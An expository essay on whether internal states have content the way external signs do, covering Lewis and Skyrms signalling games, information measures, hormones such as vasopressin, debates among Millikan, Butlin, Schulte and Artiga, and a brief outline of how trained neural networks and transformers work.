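# Do internal states have meaning in the way external signs do? Reading hormones, brain states and the states of trained networks

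## How a sign gets its meaning, and why the account might extend to internal states

The content of a sign is what the sign is about, and a sign can be right or wrong only because it has content. Sentences, maps, road signs and alarm calls all have content. Most philosophers and psychologists hold that many states inside a person have it too. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and it is false if winter will last another month. Biologists describe hormones as messages, neuroscientists describe brain cells as representing the position of a limb, and people who study artificial neural networks look for internal states that stand for a city or a programming language. Philosophers dispute whether these descriptions are literally true, and whether they are true for the same reason as a description of what a road sign means. Anyone who takes them literally also has the practical problem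 of finding out what an internal state means when nobody has written down the code.

A vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries a content, such as a sound, a pattern of ink, the level of a chemical in the blood, or a list of numbers in a computer. The same content can have many vehicles, and what a vehicle means can change with the code. A sign misrepresents when it occurs with its usual content but that content is false, as when somebody sets off a fire alarm in a building that is not on fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation. The American philosopher Fred Dretske used "indicate" only for a relation that cannot be in error, so if a state indicates that a cat is present, then a cat is present. A belief can be wrong,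 as when someone sees a small fox and believes that a cat is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of why a state has any content at all the "representational status question", and the question of why it has one content rather than another the "content-determination question".

On one old account, words have meaning because people who already have thoughts use them to convey those thoughts. The British philosopher Paul Grice gave this idea its modern form by explaining what a speaker means in terms of what the speaker intends the hearer to come to think. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, give the example of a hunter who has already searched some ground and cuts an X on a tree at the foot of the path leading there. No convention gives the X this meaning, so a second hunter works it out by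 asking what the first could have wanted to convey. The account is convincing for a case like this, but it explains the mark's meaning by the content of an intention. An intention is itself an internal state with content, so the account doesn't explain why internal states have content in the first place.

An opposite answer, also old, is that public language comes first and inner states have meaning by analogy with words. Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher writing in the 1950s, suggested that people could have arrived at the idea of a thought by supposing that something like a spoken sentence goes on silently inside them. On a strong version of this view, a belief is about spring because its role in a person's reasoning resembles the role of the sentence "spring is coming" in conversation. This works for creatures that talk but is hard to apply to a rat or a bee. If the view is right,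 the "message" in a hormone is probably just a figure of speech.

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan, also an American philosopher, offered an answer based on a pattern with three parts. A producer makes the sign, a consumer responds to it, and the two have come to fit each other over time because their cooperation was beneficial. Planer and Godfrey-Smith report her observation that this pattern can exist whether the producer and consumer are different agents or parts of one mind. They conclude that inner and outer signs may be treated the same way and that neither kind is primary in principle. Theories of this kind, known as teleosemantics, have rivals.

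On Millikan's account, an internal state has content only if it has a producer and a consumer. Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that a chain of causes is not enough for that. Being upstream or downstream of a state does not by itself make something its producer or consumer. To know what to look for inside a head, we need a clear picture of the pattern between two people, where it is easiest to see.

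### Lewis's signalling game

The clearest account comes from Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which was not written to explain minds. Lewis was answering a challenge from W. V. Quine and Morton White to the common view that language rests on convention. Conventions look like agreements, and the first speakers could not have agreed on a language without already having one. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement. It is a regularity that everyone keeps to because everyone expects the others to keep to it, and prefers to do so if they do. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, for example, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties called back, or both waited, they failed to reconnect. Residents developed the habit that the original caller rang again, and newcomers learned it by being told or by experience.

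Lewis treated signalling as a convention of this sort and used the lanterns of the American Revolution as his example. In the version philosophers tell, the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston watches the British army, and Paul Revere watches the church tower from across the water.

1. The world is in one of two states: the British are coming by land or by sea. Neither player chooses which.
2. The sexton, as sender, sees the state but can do nothing about it except hang lanterns. The sender's rule pairs each state with a sign, for instance one lantern for land and two for sea.
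3. Revere, as receiver, sees the lanterns but not the British. The receiver's rule pairs each sign with an act, for instance preparing for a land attack on seeing one lantern.
4. The act and the state together settle how well things go for both of them.

Together, the two rules pair acts with states. Only that pairing matters to the players, who both want the defenders in the right place and don't care how many lanterns it takes. In *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, Godfrey-Smith describes the arrangement as a division of labour in which the sender acts as the receiver's eyes and the receiver as the sender's hands.

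If each player always responds differently to the two cases, there are only four combinations of rules.

| | Revere prepares for land on one lantern, sea on two | Revere prepares for sea on one lantern, land on two |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea** | right every time | wrong every time |
| **Sexton hangs two for land, one for sea** | wrong every time | right every time |

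The top-left and bottom-right combinations are equilibria. In an equilibrium, as Lewis defines it, no agent could have done better by changing only their own choice. Here, if only the sexton or only Revere switches codes, the defenders go to the wrong place. Lewis called equilibria like these, in which communication succeeds, signalling systems. The two are equally good, and nothing about a single lantern makes it better suited to mean land than sea, so its meaning is conventional.

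The game also has equilibria in which the signal carries no information. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern every night whatever the British do. Revere then learns nothing from the tower, so he does best to choose the act that works best on average. If Revere ignores the tower, the sexton has no reason to start sending informative signals. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so they can stay stuck there. Game theorists call this pooling, because the sender sends the same signal in different states.

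The model explains why the sexton and Revere each follow the rule they do. The sexton hangs one lantern for land because of how Revere will respond, and Revere responds that way because of when the sexton hangs it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith treat this mutual shaping as the core of communication.

Lewis's version does not rule out the thoughts-first answer. The sexton and Revere are rational people with beliefs about the British and about each other, and the explanation of what the lanterns mean depends on what those beliefs are about. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, gives this as part of the reason the model at first had little influence on philosophers who wanted to explain content in scientific terms.

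### Selection and learning in place of reason

In a 1996 book, the philosopher of science Brian Skyrms kept the structure of Lewis's game but replaced rational choice with natural selection, so the players no longer need beliefs or any understanding. They only need fixed ways of responding, and the ways that work need to become more common.

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, uses a standard equation for this, the replicator dynamics. Let p(A) be the share of the population that follows strategy A, U(A) the average payoff to that strategy, and U the average payoff in the whole population. Then

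dp(A)/dt = p(A) [U(A) − U].

A strategy that does better than average spreads, and one that does worse declines. Suppose there is one population of senders and another of receivers, each with the two rules from the table above, and the two states are equally likely. If both populations split exactly half and half, every strategy succeeds half the time and nothing changes. But this balance is unstable. A small surplus of senders who hang one lantern for land gives an advantage to receivers who read one lantern as land. As those receivers spread, the senders gain a further advantage, until their shared code takes over. Almost every starting point leads to one of the two signalling systems, and the accidental surplus at the start determines which.

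Learning by trial and error can also produce a signalling system within a single pair of players. Skyrms pictures the sender as having one urn for each state, and the receiver as having one for each signal. To respond, a player draws a ball from the relevant urn, and its colour determines the signal or the act. If the act suits the state, each player puts back the ball and adds another of the same colour. Suppose every urn starts with one red and one black ball. After a first success, each of the two urns used holds two balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, so the chance of repeating that choice has risen from a half to two thirds. Neither player has any notion of a code, or even of a partner, yet in the simplest game, with two equally likely states, this process provably ends in a signalling system with probability one.

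Skyrms's *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* shows that this guarantee fails when one state is more common than the other. Evolution can then also end in pooling, which becomes more likely as the difference in probability grows. If the British nearly always came by sea, a receiver who always prepared for a sea landing would do nearly as well as one who watched the tower, and signalling might never get started. There can also be too few signals. With three states, three acts and only two signals, players can be right at most two thirds of the time. In Skyrms's simulations of learning, they reach that level, with the sender using the same signal for two of the states.

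Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four processes that can stabilise signalling, in rough order of how much intelligence they require: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of the successful, and rational choice. Only rational choice requires players who already have thoughts about the matter. This is important for the question of inner and outer signs because, if bacterial signals can mean something, meaning does not always come from a prior intention. Someone who puts thoughts first can reply that bacterial signals have "meaning" only in a loose sense. But that reply gives up an explanation that covers both the lantern and the bacterium, and it does not explain where thoughts get their content.

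### A sign that is right nine times in ten

Real senders make mistakes, and how often they do affects how much a receiver can learn from a sign. Suppose that land and sea are equally likely and that the sexton is right 90% of the time. Over a hundred nights, the British come by land on fifty and by sea on fifty. The sexton correctly hangs one lantern on forty-five of the land nights and mistakenly hangs one on five of the sea nights. One lantern therefore appears on fifty nights, and the British come by land on forty-five of them. Seeing one lantern should raise Revere's probability of land from 0.5 to 0.9.

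Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it moves the probabilities of the states. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, set the measure out with the lantern code. For each state, divide its probability given the signal by its probability without the signal, and take the logarithm to base 2. Then average the results, weighting each state by its probability given the signal. For one lantern the sum is

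0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits.

A sexton who never erred would provide one bit, the amount needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. An error rate of one in ten removes nearly half of that information. The two-lantern sign also carries 0.53 bits because the case is symmetrical, so 0.53 bits is the average for the whole lantern code. Information theorists call this average the mutual information between signs and states.

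The gain to the receiver is a separate quantity. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) measure it against the best a receiver can do on average without making its behaviour depend on any signal. Suppose preparing for the right attack is worth 1 and preparing for the wrong one is worth 0. Without the lanterns, Revere can do no better than prepare for the same attack every night, which is right half the time and worth 0.5 on average. If he follows the lanterns, he is right on ninety nights in a hundred and averages 0.9, a gain of 0.4 a night.

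A sign can carry information without benefiting its receiver. If Revere got the code the wrong way round, the defenders would be in the right place on only ten nights in a hundred. That is worse than ignoring the tower, yet the lanterns would still carry 0.53 bits about the British. Information can also be useless when one outcome matters much more than the other. Suppose being ready for a sea landing is worth twenty times as much as being ready for a land attack. On a night with one lantern, preparing for land is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average, and preparing for sea is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2. Revere should prepare for the sea even then, and the case for doing so is stronger on a two-lantern night, so a sensible receiver has no use for the lanterns even though they are as informative as before.

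On five of the hundred nights, there is one lantern in the tower and the British are coming by sea. Anyone who knows the code would call the sign false on those nights, but it is harder to say what makes it false, because one lantern gives a landing by sea a probability of 0.1, which is consistent with the British coming by sea on one in ten of the nights with one lantern. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, argues that Skyrms's account, like earlier ones based on information, has trouble accommodating misrepresentation. Theories of content differ over what to add, and teleosemantics adds the state of the world in which acting on the sign succeeds.

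### Signals and cues, and why interests matter

Dark clouds also change probabilities, and a farmer who sees them and brings in the hay benefits. Biologists call such things cues. A cue is informative, and creatures may use it, but no producer makes it for their benefit. Godfrey-Smith explains the difference in terms of feedback. Clouds form in the same way whether or not anybody watches the sky, while the sexton's habits depend on how Revere responds to the lanterns. Both cases have a receiver, but only the lanterns have a sender whose behavior is shaped by the consequences of their use.

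When senders and receivers adjust to each other, a code can grow more elaborate step by step. Cues have no sender, so they can't develop this way. A very intelligent observer can still learn a great deal from a cue, as a detective does from a muddy boot, but Godfrey-Smith argues that a simple mechanical reader can benefit only from simple cues. So if a simple mechanism responds well to something intricate, there is reason to suspect a sender. The genome is at least one exception, as Godfrey-Smith points out. DNA is extremely complex and cells read it with fairly simple machinery, but on his view nobody sends it. Mutation and selection made the sequences worth reading. If a complex item has a reader, then, that is good evidence that something shaped the item, but weaker evidence that a sender did.

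A sender also needs a reason to be informative, or a history of benefiting from it. If sender and receiver want opposite things, the receiver will use whatever it learns against the sender, so the sender does better to give no useful information. Once the signs are uninformative, the receiver does better to ignore them. Biologists usually conclude that signalling between parties with conflicting interests needs special support, such as a burden that falls more heavily on liars.

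Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, tested how far this holds when sending a signal does not reduce the sender's payoff. They had a computer generate games with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts. Each player has a payoff for every pairing of an act with a state, and the program drew these eighteen payoffs at random from the whole numbers between 0 and 99. They measured common interest by comparing the two players' rankings of the acts in each state. Three acts make three pairs, so there are nine pairs to compare across the three states. Their measure, C, is 1 if the players agree on which act is better in all nine pairs and 0 if they disagree in all nine. For each level of C they took 1,500 games and searched for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry some information about the state, which requires the sender to send informative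 signals and the receiver to use them.

The proportion of games with an informative equilibrium rose steadily as common interest rose. It did not reach 100% even at complete agreement, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in every state, so there is nothing to signal about. Surprisingly, a few games had an informative equilibrium even though the players ranked the acts in exactly opposite orders in every state.

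One of the paper's examples, a simplified version of a game that the computer found, shows how this is possible. In state 1 the receiver would get 5 from act 1 and 6 from act 3, while the sender would much prefer act 1. The sender always sends signal 1 in state 1, but also sends it half the time in state 2, where the receiver would get 4 from act 1 and nothing from act 3. A receiver who sees signal 1 cannot tell which of the two states it is in, but state 1 is twice as likely. Act 1 gives the receiver about 4.7 on average and act 3 gives 4, so the receiver chooses act 1, as the sender wants in state 1. At this equilibrium the acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

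The arrangement is fragile because the receiver could switch to doing act 1 every time at no loss, and the information would be gone. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also did not claim that signalling can survive in games where one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Their search method can miss equilibria, so the true proportions may be somewhat higher than they report. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith 2015), a later study that followed populations as they evolved, again found that the level of common interest strongly predicts how much information passes. So common interest is not strictly necessary for signalling, but without it signalling is rare and tends to be fragile.

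### Drawing a boundary round the game

In Skyrms's version of the game, the sender and the receiver do not have to be separate creatures. Calcott and colleagues turn the lantern code into a model of a single organism by drawing a boundary round both players, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The sexton becomes a part that responds to the surroundings, Revere becomes a part that produces behaviour, and the lanterns become an internal state that links them. The organism meets two environments and behaves suitably in each.

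Conflicting interests are mostly not a problem inside a body, because the parts of an animal generally survive and reproduce together or not at all. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez see no mystery in signalling within organisms, including by hormones, though conflicts can arise even there. It is harder to tell sender, sign and receiver apart in a body than in the Revere case, where the sexton, the lantern and Revere are separate. Signs in a body are often carried by living material that has other functions, and the part that receives one signal may also be producing another. Planer and Godfrey-Smith therefore treat being a sender-receiver system as a matter of degree, with clear and marginal cases. They also suspect that people are "enthusiastic sign-detectors" who learn habits of interpretation from words and maps, then apply them to cases that only partly fit the pattern.

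An example from Calcott and colleagues shows how an observer can be misled. Suppose the sensing part of their model organism, whenever it sends its signal, also switches on a second internal state as a by-product. The second state always matches the first, but no path leads from it to the part that acts. An observer who measured either state would get one full bit of information about what the organism is going to do, so that measure can't distinguish them. Only the first state helps cause the behaviour, which the observer could learn by tracing the wiring or by changing each state and seeing what follows. A predator could still exploit the second state, and an organism could later evolve a connection to it, but as things stand it has a producer and no consumer.

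### Trained networks in outline

Artificial neural networks are a third place to look for the pattern, after pairs of agents and living bodies. A network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through very many small calculations. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and usually makes a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is the unit's activation for this input. Units come in layers, and each layer's activations are the input to the next. Together, the activations of a layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers.

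Training sets a network's weights, which in ordinary use stay the same from one input to the next, but the network computes its activations afresh for every input. When researchers ask what a network is representing at a given moment, the vehicle they have in mind is usually a pattern of activations.

A language model is a network that works on text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, often thousands of numbers long. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Each layer of a transformer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The residual stream is the running total that passes up through the layers at each token's position. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from the positions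 of earlier tokens, and another part works on each position by itself. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token that might come next. The model writes a passage by picking a token, adding it to the text, and then running again on the longer text.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the model's prediction errors. Given a stretch of existing text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. In base 2, a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit. Backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have lowered the loss, and the training program moves each weight a little in that direction. The program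 repeats this process, using trillions of tokens for the largest models. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for whole responses.

No engineer decides what any activation in the residual stream stands for. Whatever codes a network has arose because they lowered the loss, somewhat as the codes in Skyrms's urns arose because they were rewarded. But backpropagation calculates which change would help, while the urn process depends on lucky draws to find one. The layers' interests are aligned in the sense that a single loss corrects them all together, so training doesn't favor signals from an earlier layer that mislead a later one. Candidates for producer and consumer are easy to name, since some layers add to the residual stream and later layers read from it. But every layer does both, and a pattern of activations that tracks some fact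 about the text may turn out to be like the by-product in Calcott and colleagues' organism, which is a perfect guide but isn't used by anything downstream.

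## Looking for a producer and a consumer in the body: hormones

Hormones are probably the internal states most like external signs. One organ releases a chemical into the blood, and a distant organ responds to it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith observe that a good vehicle for signals between cooperating animals takes few resources to produce, is easy to control, and is passive compared with the animals that use it. They think hormones are quite like external signals in how bodies produce and receive them, and that patterns of neural activity are different. Philosophers who disagree about the minimum a state needs to have content have used vasopressin, a hormone that limits how much water the body loses in urine, as a test case.

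### From concentrated blood to the kidneys

Human kidneys filter about 180 litres of fluid out of the blood each day, but only one or two litres leave the body as urine. The early parts of the kidney's tubules return about 90% of the filtered water to the blood at a fairly constant rate, and vasopressin adjusts how much of the remaining 10% returns (Feraille, Sassi and colleagues, 2022, *Renal water transport in health and disease*).

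1. When the body is short of water, the osmolality of the blood rises. Osmolality is the concentration of dissolved particles.
2. The extra concentration draws water out of certain cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and they shrink. The shrinking makes the neurons that produce vasopressin more active.
3. These neurons release vasopressin into the bloodstream from their endings in the pituitary gland. Release usually begins at around 290 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram of water, and it is very sensitive to small changes.
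4. In the last stretch of the kidney's tubules, vasopressin attaches to receptors on the cells of the tubule wall. This starts a chain of reactions that moves water channels from storage inside each cell to the surface facing the urine.
5. Water flows through the channels out of the urine and back into the blood, which becomes less concentrated.

Without vasopressin, this last stretch lets very little water through. Depending on the level of the hormone, a person can pass from about half a litre to about ten litres of urine a day.

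This arrangement meets Millikan's conditions because its producer and its consumer have functions that fit each other. An organ's function, in this sense, is whatever earlier organs of its kind did that explains why natural selection kept them. One function of the hypothalamus is to release vasopressin when the blood is too concentrated, and one function of the kidneys is to save water when vasopressin arrives. Saving water helps because the blood is too concentrated, and it would do harm if the blood were too dilute. So vasopressin is a representation that means, roughly, that the blood is too concentrated.

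The theory does not count every link in a biological chain as a representation. When the biceps contracts, the forearm bones move, but they don't have the function of doing something different in response, so they are not consumers and the contraction has no content. The theory also applies to types of state, so a particular state can have content even if nothing responds to it. A monkey's alarm call is still an alarm call when no other monkey is near enough to hear it. In one form of diabetes insipidus, a disease that makes people pass large amounts of dilute urine, the body releases vasopressin but the kidneys don't respond. On Millikan's account, the hormone means the same in these patients as in anyone else.

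Vasopressin also seems able to misrepresent. *Pathophysiology, symptoms, outcomes, and evaluation of hyponatremia*, a 2025 medical review, lists pain, nausea and stress among the triggers for its release, whatever the concentration of the blood. Doctors call the secretion "inappropriate" when the blood is neither too concentrated nor too low in volume. The kidneys still respond as usual by saving water, which the body doesn't need, and the sodium in the blood becomes too dilute.

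Some cases are harder to classify. According to *The Different Paths That Lead to Hypotonic Hyponatremia*, the first description of the syndrome concerned a tumour that secreted the hormone. A tumour does not have the function of signalling the state of the blood, so its vasopressin resembles a lantern left in the church tower by accident. Revere would misread the lantern, but the sexton would not have told him anything false. A fall in blood pressure also triggers vasopressin, even when the blood's concentration is normal. The 2025 review regards that release as appropriate because it helps maintain the volume of fluid in the body. If so, "the blood is too concentrated" is too narrow a translation, and "the body needs to save water" may be closer.

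### The flintlock pistol

Many philosophers think that a theory attributes content too freely if it implies that vasopressin has content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 2010 that we should attribute representations to a system only when doing so helps explain something. In his view, attributing them to plants and bacteria explains nothing, so any theory that does so is too liberal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* cite similar arguments by Kim Sterelny (1995) and William Ramsey (2007).

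The philosopher Patrick Butlin illustrates the objection with a flintlock pistol. Pulling the trigger drives a flint against steel, which produces a spark, and the spark ignites the powder. The trigger, flint and steel have the function of making a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding when the spark touches it. So the spark has a producer and a consumer, but hardly anyone would say that it tells the powder that someone has pulled the trigger, or that it orders the powder to explode. Millikan's theory could exclude the spark only on the grounds that a pistol is not alive, which seems the wrong reason.

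Butlin then argues that vasopressin is like the spark. Suppose someone asks how the kidneys keep the blood at a healthy concentration. One answer is that they save water because they receive a signal that represents high osmolality. Another is that high osmolality causes the release of vasopressin, which causes the kidneys to save water, and that the system evolved to work this way. Butlin finds the second answer just as informative as the first. If so, the word "represents" adds nothing to the explanation, and we have a reason beyond intuition to doubt that it applies. He allows that there might be very simple representations that are not worth describing as such. But because calling these signals representations explains nothing more, he sees reason to look for a narrower category whose members have more in common.

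To simplify the comparison, Butlin assumes that exactly one kind of stimulus causes the release of vasopressin, and that, when the kidneys work properly, vasopressin always makes them save more water and nothing else does. Neither assumption is quite true, which will matter later. He then looks for a condition that excludes this simplified hormone without excluding clear cases of representation. Three other examples help to test the candidate conditions.

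- Silk trees fold their leaves at night and open them in the day. A chemical known as leaf-closing factor, whose level follows the tree's internal daily clock, acts on potassium channels in the joint at the base of the leaf. Potassium and then water move in or out of the joint's cells, and the joint changes shape.
- Some ants release alarm chemicals that make other ants rush towards the source.
- Honeybees that smell a familiar flower in the hive fly out to a place where they have found that flower before. The sign here is the state inside the bee that the scent produces.

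Butlin thinks the ants and bees use representations, but that it is questionable at best whether the silk tree does. The tree's joint seems too passive to him because the chemical does everything to it, whereas an ant can do many things and responds to the alarm by running.

### Asking more of the producer

Sterelny, Burge and Peter Schulte think the difference lies in how a system produces the state. A person who walks away casts a smaller and smaller image on an observer's retina but does not seem to shrink, which psychologists call size constancy. The visual system combines several kinds of evidence at the eye to track a single distant fact. Burge thinks that perception, and representation with it, begins with abilities like this. Schulte turned the idea into a condition that a teleosemantic theory could adopt: a system must have the function of producing the state in response to some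 distant circumstance, and must do so by using a range of stimuli, each of which is evidence of that circumstance.

One argument for why this matters uses the piping plover, a small shorebird that puts on a display to lead predators away from its nest. One could explain a particular display by the exact pattern of light that reached the bird's eyes, but the bird would have done much the same if the predator had come from another direction and produced a quite different pattern. "It saw a predator" is therefore a better explanation for many purposes, because it identifies what the different patterns have in common. Philosophers call this a robust-process explanation. If only one stimulus can produce a state, citing the distant circumstance has no such advantage over citing the stimulus.

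The simplified vasopressin fails this test, as Schulte intended. So does the bee's scent state if, as Butlin plausibly assumes, only one mixture of chemicals at the antennae produces it. Butlin takes this as evidence that the test is too strict. The scent state works together with the bee's memory of where particular plants are, and rewards can change how the bee responds to it. To explain why the bee flew to one particular chrysanthemum, we need to know both what it smelled in the hive and what it had stored about the plant's location. Describing the scent state and the memory as representations makes it easier to see how they combine.

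Butlin argues more generally that how hard something is to detect has little to do with how complicated the right response is. An animal may need an elaborate visual system to recognise a predator but always respond by fleeing, or it may detect a scent with a simple receptor but have a lot to work out before it acts. Burge can deny that the bee's state is a representation, and he does say that states produced by smell usually are not. But then one of the states in what looks like the bee's reasoning about where to fly would have no content.

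### Asking more of the consumer

Butlin instead considers three conditions on the consumer and rejects two. He proposes that the third is sufficient for representation if the state also has a producer and a consumer. He leaves open whether states that pass Schulte's test but fail his own are also representations.

Perhaps a consumer must be able to behave in more than one way when the sign occurs. At least two of these behaviours would have to be part of its function, since almost any organ can malfunction. Butlin imagines a silk tree that can also make a substance that blocks the potassium channels, so that it sometimes keeps its leaves open when the level of leaf-closing factor is high. The joint would then have two proper responses to the same chemical, but it would be just as passive as before.

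Another possible requirement is that a consumer must be able to produce the same behaviour without the sign, but Butlin offers a counterexample. The requirement has some appeal because a bee can fly to a plant that it has not just smelled, so what makes it fly is partly independent of what makes it fly at the right moment. Malfunctions don't count here either. The 2025 review reports that 5–10% of patients with the syndrome of inappropriate water retention have no measurable secretion of vasopressin, but their kidneys are not performing their proper function when they save water in those circumstances. Butlin imagines a second organ that also responds to concentrated blood and releases its own hormone, with the same effect on the kidneys. The behaviour would then have two proper causes, but neither hormone would be any more like a message than vasopressin was alone.

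Butlin's preferred condition concerns two mechanisms in the consumer: the smallest one that has the function of behaving differently when the sign occurs, and the smallest one that has the function of generating the behaviour. For at least one behaviour that the sign causes, the two must be separate, meaning that neither is a component of the other, although they may share components. The silk tree fails because the potassium channels that respond to the chemical are part of the joint that moves the leaf. Vasopressin probably fails for the same reason, because the receptors and channels that respond to it are part of the machinery that moves the water. An ant meets the condition because it has one mechanism that detects the alarm and another that turns and moves its body, which it also uses for many other purposes.

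The reason for the condition is that it leaves two things to explain: how the ant runs, which we can explain without mentioning the alarm, and how it manages to run when there is something to run towards. Butlin thinks that talk of representation helps answer the second question, because signs are typically what match behaviour to circumstances. In the kidney there is only one process to describe, since the release and effect of vasopressin are how the kidneys come to save more water.

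Applied to the four cases, with vasopressin in its simplified form, the conditions give these verdicts.

| | Several kinds of evidence for one distant fact | More than one response to the sign | Same behaviour without the sign | Separate mechanisms for detecting and acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vasopressin** | no | no | no | probably not |
| **Leaf-closing factor** | no | no | no | no |
| **Ant alarm chemical** | depends on how the sender detects danger | probably not | yes | probably yes |
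| **Bee's scent state** | no | yes | yes | yes |

The third and fourth columns match for these cases. Butlin prefers the separate-mechanisms condition because adding a second hormone would change the verdict on vasopressin in the third column but not in the fourth.

Butlin's condition is less clear when the sign and its consumer are both in the brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, seems to represent how rewarding different outcomes would be, and other frontal regions use it to work out which action is best. If that calculation counts as the behaviour, a single mechanism may both respond to the activity and produce the result, in which case the condition fails. If the behaviour is the person's eventual movement, one mechanism selects it and another carries it out, so the condition holds. The condition doesn't determine which description to use. Butlin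 counts the better fit with the second description in the condition's favour, but someone who doubts the condition could equally count the ambiguity against it.

### Vasopressin without the simplification

The real hormone is less like the spark than the simplified one is. Kim, Madara and colleagues (2021), in *Neural basis for regulation of vasopressin secretion by anticipated disturbances in osmolality*, recorded the activity of vasopressin neurons in thirsty mice that had learned when to expect water. The neurons became less active as soon as a bowl of water appeared, before the mice drank. In earlier work, the same group had found that the blood did not start to become noticeably more dilute until 10 to 15 minutes after drinking began. The response to the bowl developed gradually during training, so the mice had learned it. When the researchers silenced a group of neurons in front of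 the hypothalamus, the early drop disappeared. Eating, which later makes the blood more concentrated, increases the activity of vasopressin neurons through a different circuit.

The sight of a water bowl, drinking, eating and the current state of the blood are different stimuli, but all are evidence about how concentrated the blood will soon be. That is close to what Schulte's condition demands. A defender of the condition could answer that the brain combines this evidence, so the representation is in the brain and vasopressin merely passes on the result. Stress and low blood pressure also fit the pattern less well, because they are not evidence about concentration. Still, if Schulte's test is the right one, the case against vasopressin depends on a simplification that the physiology does not support. Butlin's condition is unaffected, because the findings concern how the hormone is released,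 not how the kidney responds to it.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory would probably admit the real hormone too. Shea asks whether a system produces an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. In his example, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but a plant that also responds to light just barely does. Some critics think that if one extra input is enough to meet the requirement, it is too weak to mark an important boundary.

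### The liberal reply

Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, accepts that hormones are representations and doesn't see this as a problem. He points out that biologists routinely describe hormones as signals that organs send one another. He reconstructs the main objection from three premises: a state is a representation only if calling it one helps to explain something; causes and functions completely explain what simple states do; and if causes and functions completely explain something, content adds nothing to the explanation.

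Artiga rejects the third premise. On a teleosemantic theory, having content just is having certain functions, so explaining something by those functions does not compete with explaining it by content. In the same way, explaining a flood by the movement of H₂O does not rule out water as the cause. An objector who insists that the two explanations compete therefore assumes that teleosemantics is false, which is the point in dispute.

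Artiga also answers the argument from the plovers. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals on them. When researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers took 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile, so the chemical alone seems to matter. Artiga replies that other species of social insect use different cues to do the same job, and that these ants might have evolved to use one of them. "They remove dead nestmates" covers all these possibilities, while a description of the chemical covers only one. He admits that these possibilities are more remote than a predator coming from another direction, since they require a different evolutionary past. But he argues that a ban on such comparisons would also exclude innate human representations. One study suggests that five-month-old infants have a built-in template for spiders, and certain fixed shapes would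 trigger it whether or not there was a spider.

Artiga's later paper, *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, goes further and argues that many simple detectors are full representations rather than borderline ones. His main example is AN2, a neuron in the field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*. Bats hunt crickets at night using ultrasound. About a quarter of the 60 to 70 receptors in the cricket's ears respond mainly to high frequencies. These receptors excite AN2, whose firing is necessary and sufficient to make the cricket steer away. Artiga argues that AN2's content, roughly that there is a bat nearby, does the three things people expect of content.

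One role of content is to explain behaviour. Artiga borrows Dretske's distinction between what triggers a response on one occasion and why the animal responds that way at all. A bat's cry explains why AN2 fires on a particular night. Firing in AN2 makes a cricket turn because, in the cricket's ancestors, this firing went with bats, and selection favoured crickets that turned away. Dretske allowed content to play this role only when an animal had learned the response. He argued that an insect with an innate response would go on fleeing even if some recent freak of nature had made the state a sign of a willing mate. Artiga replies that an animal with a learned response would also go on fleeing until it had time to learn something else. That seems right, and it leaves Dretske without a good reason to treat learning differently from evolution here.

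Artiga also thinks that attributing content guides research. Scientists who took AN2 to carry a message asked which feature of its firing carried it, and they found that short bursts predict the cricket's escape, while isolated spikes do not. This is weaker evidence for his view, because a scientist who thought only in terms of causes could have run the same experiment to find out which kind of firing makes the cricket turn.

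Finally, the content can be false, since AN2 can fire when there is no bat. Artiga gives more weight to a similar case, pheromone traps for clothes moths. A male flies into the trap because something in him represents a receptive female. No female is there, so she can't be among the causes of his flight. An explanation of the flight has to say that the mechanism evolved to bring males to females, which on Artiga's view is already a statement about content. Adding only that the pheromone usually occurs with females would not be enough, because it also occurs with night-time, and traps may outnumber females.

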